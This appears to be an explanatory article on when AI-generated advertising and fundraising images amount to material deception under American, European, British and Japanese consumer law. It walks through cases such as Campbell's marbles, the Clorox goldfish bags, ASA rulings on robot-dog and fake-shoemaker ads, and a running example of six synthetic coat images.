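# When AI-generated imagery in advertising and fundraising becomes material deception under consumer law

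## The legal test for deception and who applies it

Deceptive advertising misleads people about something likely to affect what they buy, pay or do. Most countries forbid it, under rules much older than the software that now makes many advertising images. A generative AI system is a program that produces images, video, sound or text from an instruction. Advertisers use these systems to show products in invented places and to create models and customers who do not exist, and charities use them to illustrate appeals for money. A *synthetic image* is a picture or video that such a system has wholly made or has altered in substance.

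Advertisers have always staged, retouched and exaggerated, and consumer law leaves them room to do so, including with synthetic images. An image becomes unlawful when it gives people a false belief about something that matters to their choice. American lawyers call this material deception, and the standard account of it is a letter that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in 1983.

### The three elements

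The agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, under which "unfair or deceptive" acts or practices in commerce are unlawful. Congress left the word "deceptive" undefined in Section 5, and for decades its meaning lay scattered across agency and court decisions. When a House committee inquired, the FTC (1983) drew the decisions together in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, over the dissent of two commissioners. The statement is not a statute, but FTC officials and their critics still argue from it. An advertisement is deceptive if:

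- it involves a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer;
- that consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- the representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

The word "likely" in the first of these means that the FTC does not have to find anyone the advertisement actually fooled. The representation can be express, or it can be an *implied claim*, a factual message that the advertisement does not state but that viewers reasonably take from it. The FTC can often find an implied claim by examining the advertisement. When the meaning is less clear, it needs outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony, or copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took from it.

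An omission misleads when the seller leaves out something buyers need to avoid a false belief. Here too, the FTC sometimes needs proof of what buyers assume. In the 1976 Leonard Porter case, it alleged that a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska led customers to think Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that customers assumed this, and they would not infer it merely from looking at the goods.

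An advertisement can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The FTC judges the *net impression*, the message that the advertisement conveys as a whole. In the words of a 1963 court decision that the FTC adopted, it looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". For example, the label on Listerine mouthwash carried a line about killing germs by the million directly before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two lines together conveyed that the product could prevent or cure colds. The same rule applies to pictures. In 1982 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency may examine the "visual and aural imagery" of advertisements, since otherwise an advertiser could deceive by any means except words.

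Under this test, fine print may not correct a misleading headline, and a money-back guarantee is no defence because the buyer still bears the trouble of returning the goods. A seller who uses deception to make first contact with a customer may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for any objective claim, because readers assume they have one.

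The FTC does not have to prove that an advertiser intended to deceive. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objected to much of a recent FTC proposal about AI companies but agreed that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability. Sayyed called the principle well settled, citing a 2005 appeals court decision and the FTC's 1991 decision against the food company Kraft. Intent can still count against an advertiser, because the FTC presumes that a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if the advertiser meant to convey it. The irrelevance of motive matters for synthetic images because image generators often add or change details that nobody requested. A jeweller who did not notice that the software had enlarged the stone in a ring cannot use that oversight as a defence.

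The third element, *materiality*, excludes falsehoods that make no difference to anyone. Mufarrige (2026), the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, illustrated it with a car in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. Buyers can drive without knowing how the engine works, so a seller's silence about its mechanics does them no harm, but they need to know the full price before they decide. A falsehood can also be material if it affects conduct other than a purchase. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which affected people who already owned the car. The agency presumes that some kinds of claim, including express claims, are material, and may look for evidence on others. It also treats materiality and injury as one concept, so if consumers would probably have chosen differently without the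 false impression, they have probably been harmed.

### The reasonable consumer and the average consumer

Because some people will misunderstand anything, the FTC judges deception from the standpoint of the *reasonable consumer*, a person acting reasonably in the circumstances. In its usual example, from a 1963 decision, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in America who uses the name is not being deceptive under this test.

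A reading of an advertisement can be reasonable even if most people do not share it. The FTC treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, but it attached no percentage to that phrase. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate.

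When an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Children may not know that advertisers exaggerate, and terminally ill people may be especially open to claims of a cure. The rule can also favour the advertiser, as when the FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

In the European Union the corresponding law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has written into its national law. Under the directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive, even if every fact in it is correct. The deception must concern one of a list of matters, such as the product's main characteristics or its price. It must also be likely to cause the *average consumer* to take a *transactional decision* that they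 would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is any decision on whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or use a product. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the term broadly, to include the decision to enter a shop.

The average consumer is a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under the directive's recitals, judges and authorities must use their own judgement, not a statistical test, to decide how such a person would typically react. In 2024 the Court of Justice added that the definition allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair people's decisions.

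The American and European tests usually lead to the same answer, but American law allows for several reasonable readings and protects a sizeable minority who hold one of them, while European law centres on the typical reaction of the average consumer. If a quarter of viewers take a picture to be a record of a real event, an FTC lawyer can argue that the quarter is enough. A European authority has the harder task of showing that this reaction is typical, although national practice varies, and German courts have accepted that misleading a considerable share of average consumers is enough.

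European judges assume a consumer who is observant and circumspect, while the FTC accepts that reasonable people may glance only at a headline and often do not read a whole advertisement. That difference could matter when the only disclosure that a scene is artificial is a small notice beside the picture.

Under European law, an authority may also judge a practice by the average member of the group the trader aimed it at. It may do the same for a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. This can apply even when the trader did not target the vulnerable group.

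### Who enforces the rules

In the United States, the FTC is the main federal enforcer. It investigates and sues companies, and settles many cases through orders that bind the company afterwards. Its power to recover money weakened in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not authorise refunds. For about forty years, the agency had obtained most of its refunds in fraud cases through that section. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to a Senate committee, the agency called the ruling correct and noted that Congress could restore the power by legislation.

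Every state also has its own statute against deceptive trade practices, and its attorney general can sue under it, alone or with the FTC. In April 2026 the FTC and Maryland's attorney general settled a joint case against Lindsay Automotive Group, a car dealer, over deceptively low advertised prices. Customers may be able to claim refunds on more than $75 million in charges, and Maryland will administer the payments. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) notes that such state laws are valid unless they conflict with federal law so sharply that the two cannot coexist.

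Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under most state statutes, and a class action can cost a company far more than any single buyer lost. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who complained that it had advertised AI features before they were available.

Competitors have a federal claim of their own under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, which also covers false advertising. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), the claimant must show five things:

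- the rival made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising;
- the statement deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial segment of its audience;
- the deception was material;
- the rival caused the statement to enter interstate commerce;
- the claimant has suffered injury or is likely to.

A court can presume that a literally false statement deceived people, but if the statement is only misleading, the claimant typically has to bring a consumer survey or similar evidence. A winning competitor can recover damages and the rival's profits, but the most valuable remedy is often an early injunction that stops the campaign before trial.

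Many American advertising disputes never reach a court. The National Advertising Division, an arm of the industry-funded non-profit BBB National Programs, hears challenges that companies bring against each other's advertisements and also picks cases itself. It can recommend that an advertiser change or drop a claim, but it cannot compel the advertiser to do so. Most advertisers comply, and the division can refer the others to the FTC.

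National authorities, such as the competition authority in Italy, enforce the directive rather than a single European Union agency. In some countries, including Germany, competitors and consumer associations do much of the enforcement through the courts. The United Kingdom kept the substance of the directive after it left the Union, and those rules are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken these rules and to fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

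Most British complaints about advertisements go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent body that the advertising industry funds. It applies the CAP Code, which an industry committee writes, to non-broadcast advertisements. The ASA cannot fine anyone, but it publishes its rulings, tells advertisers to withdraw or change advertisements, and can refer those who persist to officials with legal powers.

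### The same rules whatever tool made the picture

British and American regulators say that the use of AI changes none of this. In its guidance for advertisers, *AI and Deepfakes*, the ASA describes the CAP Code as media-neutral, so the same rules apply however the content was made. It adds that advertisers remain responsible for any AI output they use, and that an AI-made celebrity endorsement realistic enough to mislead is likely to breach the Code.

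The ASA supported this with three of its rulings, and the law firm Lewis Silkin has set out their facts. In the most useful one, a pyjama advertisement for the clothing company Stripe & Stare appeared on a gaming website in 2022 and showed a model with her top open. Google's automated tools had produced the advertisement, but the ASA held the company primarily responsible for it. All three rulings were about offensive or socially irresponsible images, so they are good evidence of who is responsible for automated output but weaker evidence of how the ASA will treat a synthetic image that misrepresents a product.

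American officials have said much the same about AI in general. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud, but should not become an overall regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In July the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers, and Sayyed welcomed its affirmation that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

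These statements concern AI products and the claims companies make about them, not advertising images. Their reasoning extends easily to images, however, because Section 5 has no exception for any technique, and the agency was judging the images in advertisements long before computers could generate them.

The FTC has also declined to hold toolmakers liable merely because customers might misuse a tool. In 2024 it issued an order barring Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews, from offering any service for that purpose. It set the order aside in December 2025. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC had not alleged in its original complaint that Rytr had itself created deceptive marketing, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know its customers were using the product unlawfully. On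 that reasoning, the FTC is much more likely to act against a business that publishes a misleading synthetic image than against the company whose general-purpose software made it.

Some newer statutes require a label on AI-made advertising, but they apply in addition to the law of deception.

### Six pictures of a coat

One example runs through the legal questions that follow. A shop sells a real wool coat and advertises it with six synthetic images:

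- (a) a dragon wearing the coat;
- (b) a photograph of the real coat, set on a mountain that does not exist;
- (c) a generated picture of the coat in which the weave is thicker than the weave of the real one;
- (d) a generated video of water running off the coat;
- (e) a generated woman who says that she has worn the coat for three winters;
- (f) an appeal to buy a coat for "Amina", a child whom the software generated.

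For each picture, the shop has to ask what a reasonable viewer would come to believe, whether that belief is false, and whether it is likely to affect what the viewer does.

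## Pictures as claims about a product

A shop makes an express claim when it prints "thick wool" beside a coat, and an implied claim to much the same effect when it publishes only a close-up of a thick weave. Either can mislead a buyer. The main difference is that someone must first establish what viewers would take from the picture, whereas the meaning of the printed words needs no evidence, so a regulator only has to show that they are untrue.

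### How an agency reads a picture

Lawyers use the term *facial analysis* for the FTC's method of identifying an implied claim from the advertisement itself. An FTC policy text lists images among the things the agency examines, along with the juxtaposition of phrases and the nature of the claim. Arguing that an advertisement makes an implied claim in this way may take a few pages and no research.

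Advertisers have objected that this method lets officials find whatever they like in an advertisement. Kraft raised that objection in a federal appeals court after the FTC ruled against advertising for its cheese slices. Kraft had said that each slice contained five ounces of milk, and one commercial showed milk rising in a glass to a five-ounce mark. Kraft did use that much milk, but processing removed about 30 per cent of the calcium, and the FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. In 1992 the court held that the FTC did not need a survey to find this claim, because it was reasonably clear from the advertisements themselves.

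Facial analysis works best for things that a picture shows plainly, such as size, colour, quantity and visible ingredients. A box can also convey a claim about quantity. In the 1974 Avalon Industries case, an FTC judge reasoned that ordinary people expect the size of a package to bear some relation to the quantity inside. Pictures are much less clear about who made a product or where, which is why the commissioners wanted evidence beyond the goods themselves in the case of the unmarked Alaskan crafts. Advertisers can also submit their own surveys, and the FTC has promised to consider such evidence carefully in every case.

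### Marbles in the soup

The best-known American case about a misleading food picture concerned a bowl of real soup. In the late 1960s, Campbell's advertisements showed a bowl that appeared ready to eat and prepared according to the directions on the can, with plenty of solid ingredients at the surface. In many of the pictures, clear glass marbles at the bottom of the bowl kept the solid pieces from sinking, so the soup seemed to contain more of them than it did.

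The FTC (1970) charged Campbell and its advertising agency, Batten, Barton, Durstine & Osborn, with deception, though it acknowledged that the case did not involve an "affirmative misstatement of fact". Only the picture misrepresented how much solid food a can contained.

The two companies signed a consent order, a settlement in which they admitted no violation, so no court has tested the FTC's charge. The order barred Campbell from misrepresenting the ingredients of any of its foods and from presenting as proof any demonstration that did not prove the point. Each later violation could carry a penalty of up to $5,000.

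A student group called SOUP (Students Opposing Unfair Practices) thought this too lenient. It wanted Campbell's future advertisements to disclose that the FTC had challenged the earlier ones. The commissioners agreed that they had the power to require such a notice but declined to do so. They wrote that they had more important work and that the marbles had endangered nobody's health. Commissioner Mary Gardiner Jones dissented, arguing that Congress had not limited the agency's concern to health and safety.

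The order excused the advertising agency if it neither knew nor had reason to know that a picture was false, but it gave Campbell no such excuse. A shop that commissions synthetic images is in Campbell's position, and its designer is in the agency's. A generator asked for an appetising bowl of soup may add vegetables without being asked to, so the picture can mislead without anyone using marbles.

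### When a picture is literally false

A competitor who sues under the Lanham Act has to decide early whether to allege literal falsity, which needs no survey, or a merely misleading message. This choice can greatly affect the evidence required, as Dorsey & Whitney's *In What Way is False Advertising False* (2016) explains. Consumers cannot bring these suits because they are not "engaged in commerce" in the sense the statute requires, according to Beebe's *Trademark Law* (2018).

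A picture can be literally false. The standard example is *S.C. Johnson & Son, Inc. v. The Clorox Company*, a 2001 decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1999 Clorox, which made Glad-Lock storage bags, ran commercials that showed one of its bags beside a rival Ziploc Slide-Loc bag, each holding water and an animated goldfish. When the bags turned upside down, the Glad-Lock bag did not leak, while the Ziploc bag dripped about once every second or two and its fish called for help.

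S.C. Johnson, which made Ziploc bags, hired an expert to test them. The expert filled the bags with water, rotated them for 10 seconds and held them upside down for another 20:

- 37 per cent did not leak at all;
- more than half either did not leak or dripped no faster than once every 20 seconds;
- only slightly more than one in ten dripped once a second or faster.

The trial judge banned the commercials in January 2000. Clorox then released a milder version in which the Ziploc bag appeared twice, about eight seconds apart, and leaked one large drop each time. Clorox argued that this accurately showed a slow leak. The judge banned that version too, along with a print advertisement that showed a single drop, and the appeals court agreed. The bag was off the screen between the two drops, so viewers saw it only when it was leaking and could not tell that the leak was slow. The background also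 showed three puddles, although only two drops had fallen.

Clorox mainly argued that the judge had read an implied message into the advertisements and therefore needed survey evidence. The appeals court replied that the images themselves were false because they depicted Slide-Loc bags as always leaking. It relied on its own 1982 ruling against Tropicana, whose commercial showed somebody squeezing oranges straight into a carton, although Tropicana heated the juice and sometimes froze it.

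The obviously fictional talking goldfish did not protect Clorox, because the dripping bag beside it was a claim about a real product. Some bags really did leak that fast, but the picture was false because it presented an unusual result as normal. Real footage of an unusually leaky bag would have been false for the same reason. Sellers whose goods vary from piece to piece face this risk when they generate an image of the best possible example.

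The trial judge had also found the advertisements "false by necessary implication", meaning that viewers would unavoidably draw a false conclusion that the pictures did not show, in this case that soups and sauces would leak as fast as water. The appeals court had not yet recognised this doctrine and left the point undecided, but it adopted the doctrine in another case in 2007. If a picture can reasonably be read in more than one way, a competitor still needs evidence of how people read it.

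### Better in the picture than in the parcel

The most common complaint about synthetic images in online selling is that the product looks better on screen than on arrival. The clearest ruling on this comes from Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). In January 2026 a trader called WiggyDog ran a paid advertisement for a robot dog on Meta's platforms. It showed puppies climbing out of a toy box, walking, wagging their tails and licking a hand. The voice-over, in the character of a grandmother, said the toy had fooled a neighbour who was a vet. Twenty-two people complained to the ASA that the advertisement exaggerated how the toy looked and what it could do.

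The company behind WiggyDog said it had withdrawn the advertisement and was reviewing its procedures. It sent no evidence of how the toy looked or worked. The ASA upheld the complaints under its rules on misleading advertising, substantiation and exaggeration, and told the company not to suggest, "through claims or images", that its product looked or behaved like a real dog.

The ASA did not establish how the trader had made the footage, and described the puppies as apparently real, AI-generated or both. Knowing which would not have changed the outcome, because footage of a live puppy misleads the buyer of a robot as badly as AI-generated footage does. The ruling is weaker evidence of how the ASA would judge a picture with no words, because the voice-over made most of the same claims. The ASA also based its ruling on the trader's failure to supply evidence, not on an inspection of the toy.

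The American watchdog group TINA.org published an alert, *Wuffy and Other ‘AI’ Dogs*, about a YouTube advertisement with almost the same script, except that the proud grandparent was a grandfather. STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned* reported that ITV journalists had found AI videos for several other products whose buyers received something very different. Neither the alert nor the news report is a ruling on the other sellers.

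An earlier ASA case concerned pictures that misled people about the seller. In November 2024, a Facebook advertisement and a website for Henry's Boots showed a man making shoes in a workshop. The text said that Henry had made every pair by hand for over thirty years and was now closing down, with up to 80 per cent off. A mocked-up newspaper carried a headline about his farewell. The ASA understood that the pictures were AI-generated and that Henry did not exist.

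The ASA opened the case itself and asked for evidence that Henry made the boots, that the business was closing, and that the promised lifetime guarantee existed. The trader never replied. The ASA upheld all three points and a fourth about the missing business address, and referred the matter to the industry committee's compliance team.

The ASA ruled against Henry's Boots because nobody had shown that the boots were handmade or that the shop was closing. It did not treat the use of a generated face as a breach in itself. A real shoemaker with a real workshop could probably have used a synthetic portrait without breaking these rules, while a trader making the same unproven claims with stock photographs of an actor would still have lost. The ASA also made no finding on whether the boots matched their pictures.

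### Lashes, retouching and filters

British and American regulators faced the same problem with cosmetics long before image generators existed. In 2007 the ASA ruled against L'Oréal over mascara advertisements that did not disclose that Penélope Cruz was wearing some individual false lashes. In 2011 it ruled against two more L'Oréal brands, Lancôme and Maybelline, because the company could not show that retouched pictures of Julia Roberts and Christy Turlington reflected what the make-up could do. In 2021 it applied the same reasoning to beauty filters after influencers used them in Instagram posts for two tanning brands.

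None of these rulings forbids false lashes, retouching or filters in general. British guidance for cosmetics advertisers distinguishes changes that affect how well the product appears to work from changes that do not. An advertiser may remove a few stray hairs from a picture for a face cream, but may not smooth the wrinkles that the cream is supposed to reduce.

The National Advertising Division, the American industry body, reached a similar position in 2011 when it reviewed a CoverGirl mascara advertisement. The small print disclosed that the company had enhanced the lashes after the photograph was taken. Procter & Gamble, which owned the brand, dropped the advertisement. In the division's view, an advertiser cannot use a photograph to show what a cosmetic does and then disclaim that message in small print.

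When L'Oréal retouched a photograph, it could compare the result with an original in which a real person wore the product. A wholly AI-generated model has never worn mascara, so the picture cannot be evidence of what the mascara does. On the reasoning of these rulings, an advertiser that uses such a model to show the product's effect would need separate proof that the mascara makes real lashes look like that.

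### Food on the menu and food on the plate

Restaurants have attracted much of the recent public anger about AI-generated images. *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (Sataua, 2026) describes a post, viewed 2.8 million times, about AI pictures outside New York delis and cafés. In San Francisco, online commenters compared the focaccia in a new café's AI pictures to a loofah and a lung. The owners said the pictures were temporary while they got their first restaurant running, and a Chicago deli gave a similar explanation.

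These were complaints, not rulings, and many were about ugly images. An image that makes a sandwich look worse than it is gives people no reason to buy it. The legal risk comes from generated pictures that people find convincing. Rebecca Tushnet, who teaches advertising law at Harvard, told Sataua that a picture could be deceptive if a reasonable consumer would take it as a claim about the food's composition or quality, but probably would not be if it only showed the general kind of dish. Libby O'Neill, an advertising lawyer, said that an image alone can be a claim about size, quantity or ingredients, and that an "AI-generated" label explains how the picture was made but does not correct a false belief about the food.

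The food photographer Eric Wolfinger told Gazetteer SF that diners accept some difference between a photograph of a dish and the dish itself. American courts have taken a similar view of conventional photographs. In 2023 a federal judge in New York dismissed a class action that accused McDonald's and Wendy's of making burgers look larger than they were. The judge found no proof that the chains had served smaller burgers than they advertised, and compared the pictures to any company's use of attractive images. The same year, a judge in Florida dismissed claims about Burger King's television and online advertising but allowed a contract claim about the pictures on its menu boards to continue, without deciding whether they were deceptive.

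The FTC is unlikely to fill the gap with cases about inexpensive food. Under its 1983 statement, it looks closely before bringing a deception case about cheap goods that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since sellers who disappoint customers lose repeat business. That reasoning applies better to a neighbourhood deli than to a kitchen that sells only through a delivery app or a restaurant that depends on tourists. It is also weaker when the picture shows an ingredient that the dish does not contain. Gazetteer SF lists nonexistent ingredients among the flaws of generated food pictures, and a customer who orders a dish for its prawns and gets none has a stronger complaint than one whose burger patty is thinner than pictured.

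In March 2025, The Star's *KPDN* (2025) reported that Malaysia's consumer ministry expected food businesses to label AI-generated photographs clearly, although the ministry had not yet received specific complaints about such images on delivery platforms.

### Japan's rule on superior appearances

Japan has a reputation for the strictest rules on food pictures. PetaPixel's *Misleading Photos on Product Packaging are Illegal in Japan* (2025) reported on viral videos in which creators said a company would face a lawsuit if its product differed from the picture in size, shape or colour. The law behind these claims, the *Act against Unjustifiable Premiums and Misleading Representations* (Japanese Law Translation, 1962), is less absolute. It covers advertising of all kinds, and Ikeda, Someya and colleagues (2025), in *Advertising and Marketing 2025*, call it Japan's primary law on the content of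 consumer advertising. The Consumer Affairs Agency helps enforce it.

Monolith Law Office explains that a business may not suggest to general consumers that its goods are *significantly superior* to the actual goods. A picture of noodles with one more slice of pork than the bowl contains might break this rule, but a picture with slightly glossier broth probably would not. The act therefore has a threshold, similar to materiality in American law, that the popular version leaves out.

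Officials can order a business to stop and can impose a monetary penalty. According to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, recent amendments also allow a fine of up to one million yen, without a prior order, for a business that knows or accepts that its representation is improper. The act also applies to firms outside Japan.

In November 2026, News On Japan's *AI-Generated Images Spread to Restaurant Menus in Japan* reported that such images were increasingly common on restaurant signs and menus. gen-ai.news' *AI-Generated Food Photos are Causing Concern in Japan* (2026), a short second-hand summary, found no major enforcement action so far and called it unclear whether the act fully covers these pictures. That doubt seems overstated, because the test depends on what a representation suggests about the goods, and a generated image of a bowl of noodles can suggest four slices of pork as effectively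 as a photograph.

### The product and its surroundings

Many advertisers follow the rule that they may invent the background but must not alter the product. This is a good first guide, because a buyer who sees a kettle on a generated kitchen counter expects to receive only the kettle.

It fails when people use the background to judge the product. The workshop behind Henry's boots was only a setting, but it led buyers to believe a craftsman had made them. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used to Deceive Food Delivery Consumers in China* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes merchants who generated pictures of nonexistent storefronts. Customers received only the food and never visited the premises, but the storefront was their main evidence of where the food came from and what kind of kitchen had cooked it.

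The rule comes under most strain with hotels and homes, where the surroundings are part of what people pay for. Suppose a hotel advertises a room and uses AI to generate the view from the window. The bed, the carpet and the walls are accurate. Whether the picture is deceptive depends on how the view outside compares with the real one:

- **The real view, restored.** Bright daylight often turns a window white in a photograph. If the hotel fills the gap with an accurate picture of what guests see, nobody acquires a false belief.
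- **A bluer sky.** Guests know that weather changes, and few would take one sunny picture as a forecast. The answer could change if the hotel sits in fog for most of the year and sells itself on sunshine.
- **A missing building site.** If the hotel erases the cranes next door, the guest expects a quiet outlook and does not get one.
- **An invented sea.** If the room faces a car park, the picture is false about something for which hotels commonly charge extra.

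The FTC accepts a higher price for a product with a certain feature as evidence that consumers care about that feature, so a hotel that charges more for its sea-view rooms can hardly argue that the view is mere decoration. The goldfish case also suggests that if only ten of the hotel's hundred rooms face the sea, a picture of the sea may be accurate for those ten and still mislead guests who book any of the others. The hotel can avoid this by stating which type of room the picture shows.

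California has adopted much the same approach for homes. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 723 has required estate agents who advertise a property with a digitally altered image to disclose the alteration and give buyers access to the original. The rule covers changes to furniture, walls, views through windows and neighbouring properties, but not ordinary corrections of light and colour that leave the property's appearance unchanged. Virtual furniture can mislead buyers even though they know it does not come with the house, because a sofa drawn too small makes the room look bigger than it is.

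### The coat on the mountain and the coat with the thicker weave

Picture (b) places a photograph of the real coat on a mountain that does not exist. The coat's cut, colour and texture are shown accurately, and buyers are not buying the mountain, so inventing it does not by itself make the advertisement deceptive. The shop should still check that the software did not change the coat's colour or drape when blending it into the scene. It should also check that the coat is fit for severe cold, since a snowy summit may lead people to expect that. If the coat is a light one for city wear, the scene would be misleading about its warmth. If the coat is suitable and its appearance is unaltered, picture (b) is lawful.

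Picture (c) is harder to defend because the generated weave is thicker than the real one and the picture invites buyers to judge the cloth by looking at it. An FTC lawyer could probably identify the claim from the image without a survey, as in the Kraft case. A rival coat maker could compare the coat with the picture and argue that the picture is literally false. The ASA would ask the shop for evidence that the coat looks like its picture, and the shop would have none.

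The shop's best argument is that the difference is too small to matter. If it falls within the normal variation of the cloth, buyers get what they expected, and in Japan the pictured coat would not be significantly superior to the real one. But if a buyer who opened the parcel would notice the thinner cloth, the picture is false about the coat's material, which is one of the main reasons to choose it. That is very likely to be deceptive in all these legal systems. The simplest remedy is to photograph the real coat.

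## Puffery and obvious fantasy

A picture can only mislead people who believe it. An advertisement showing a dragon in a thick coat may convince buyers that the coat is thick, because many coats are, but it will not convince them that the dragon is real. *Puffery* is the legal term for exaggeration or vague praise that ordinary consumers do not take as a statement of fact. Advertisers need no evidence for puffery because it makes no factual claim that could be proved.

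### Boasts and vague praise

A widely used American definition comes from the Fifth Circuit's *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), a decision of the federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas. Puffery takes at least two forms:

- an exaggerated boast on which no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying;
- a general claim to be better than the competition, so vague that it can only be an opinion.

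Puffery includes exaggerated boasts, such as a shop's claim that its coat "laughs at blizzards," and vague claims of superiority, such as "a better coat."

Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995, and its rival Pizza Hut later sued. A jury found the slogan false or misleading, and the trial court banned it and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75. The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment. It held that the slogan, standing alone, was an opinion because nobody can measure whether one ingredient is "better" than another without knowing in what respect.

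Some of the advertisements did specify how the pizza was better. They contrasted Papa John's fresh-packed tomatoes and filtered water with its rivals' tomato concentrate and tap water, and closed with the slogan. Pizza Hut conceded these facts, but the evidence showed no measurable difference in the resulting sauce or dough. The judges held that "better" had acquired a factual and misleading meaning in those advertisements. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the message mattered to people buying pizza.

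A picture can give a vague word a specific meaning. The slogan "a better coat" on a plain background is an opinion, but over an AI-generated close-up of a thick weave, it gives buyers reason to read "better" as "thicker".

The FTC takes much the same position in its 1983 statement. It generally does not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, or subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. A shop may therefore call its coat beautiful, but the exception for appearance does not cover a picture that shows the wrong weave, since anyone can check the picture against the coat.

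The FTC's main example of the limit on puffery is a television antenna that the company Jay Norris advertised as an "electronic miracle". The company said this was puffery. The commissioners accepted that people use the word "miracle" loosely, but they noted that here it would make buyers more likely to believe the other grossly exaggerated claims around it. In an earlier case, they had ruled that sellers have some latitude to puff but may not claim benefits their goods lack.

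The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar exception, which preserves the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated statements or statements not meant literally. The exception directly follows the rule that protects vulnerable groups, so an advertiser's exaggeration is not prohibited merely because a credulous person might take it literally. In Britain, the CAP Code allows obvious exaggerations, and claims that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, as long as they do not materially mislead.

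### A television picture too bad to be believed

The definitions above were written for words, and in 2007 the Second Circuit, which had decided the goldfish case, had to adapt them to pictures in *Time Warner Cable, Inc. v. DIRECTV, Inc.* A cable company had sued the satellite broadcaster DirecTV over advertisements that split the screen in two. The half labelled "DIRECTV" showed a sharp image, such as a football player. The half labelled "OTHER TV" showed the same image as coloured blocks so coarse that viewers could hardly tell what it was.

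DirecTV did not dispute that this misrepresented cable television, but argued that the distortion was too extreme for anyone to believe. The trial judge disagreed and banned the advertisements, because many buyers of high-definition sets did not know what ordinary programmes would look like on them.

The appeals court lifted the ban. It reasoned that vague praise has no counterpart in pictures, because "images cannot be vague or broad". A picture of a product usually shows something specific that a court can compare with the facts. An image can therefore be puffery only in the first form, exaggeration that no reasonable buyer would rely on.

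Much of the evidence for DirecTV came from Time Warner's own engineer, who testified that the blocks in DirecTV's ads looked like an over-enlarged photograph, not the wavy or snowy picture that a poor cable signal might produce. The judges found it hard to imagine that any consumer would be fooled, since a company that delivered such a picture could not stay in business.

Under the ruling, a slightly snowy picture would have been more accurate than the one DirecTV showed but much harder to defend as puffery. This matters for synthetic images because generators are good at producing plausible detail. A designer who asks one for "bad cable reception" may well get a slightly snowy picture.

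The court treated DirecTV's television commercials differently. In one of them, William Shatner, as Captain Kirk of *Star Trek*, praised his new DirecTV service and said that "settling for cable would be illogical". In context, the line meant that cable's high-definition picture was worse. That was untrue, and the court upheld the ban on the commercial. As with the talking goldfish, the obviously fictional setting did not excuse the false claim.

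### The fighter jet

The best-known American case about a joke in an advertisement was a contract dispute. In the mid-1990s Pepsi ran a promotion in which customers could exchange points for T-shirts, sunglasses and other goods. Its television commercial ended with a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet beside his school's bicycle rack, with the caption "HARRIER FIGHTER 7,000,000 PEPSI POINTS". John Leonard, a viewer in Seattle, learned that he could buy extra points for ten cents each. He sent in 15 points and a cheque for $700,008.50 and asked for the jet, which cost about $23 million.

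Judge Kimba Wood ruled for Pepsi in 1999. She held that the commercial was not an offer, that no reasonable person could have thought it was one, and that no signed writing supported a contract of that size. The court of appeals affirmed for substantially the same reasons in *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc.* (2000). Mark's *Contracts Class Simulation* (2024) reproduces Wood's opinion for law students.

Wood pointed to the commercial's story as evidence that it was a joke. The pilot wore no helmet, worried about his hair and remarked that flying "sure beats the bus". No school would provide landing space for a pupil's warplane, and $700,000 was too low a price to be credible. None of these clues depended on image quality, so a more realistic jet would not have changed the result.

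The case helps show what makes a joke obvious, but it is little help in deciding how many people can miss the joke before an ad becomes deceptive. Wood refused to let Leonard gather evidence of how other viewers understood the commercial because she thought their beliefs would not make his more reasonable. That evidence would count in a deception case, where misleading a significant minority can be enough. Pepsi later raised the jet's price in the commercial to 700 million points and added the words "Just Kidding".

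### What photorealism takes away

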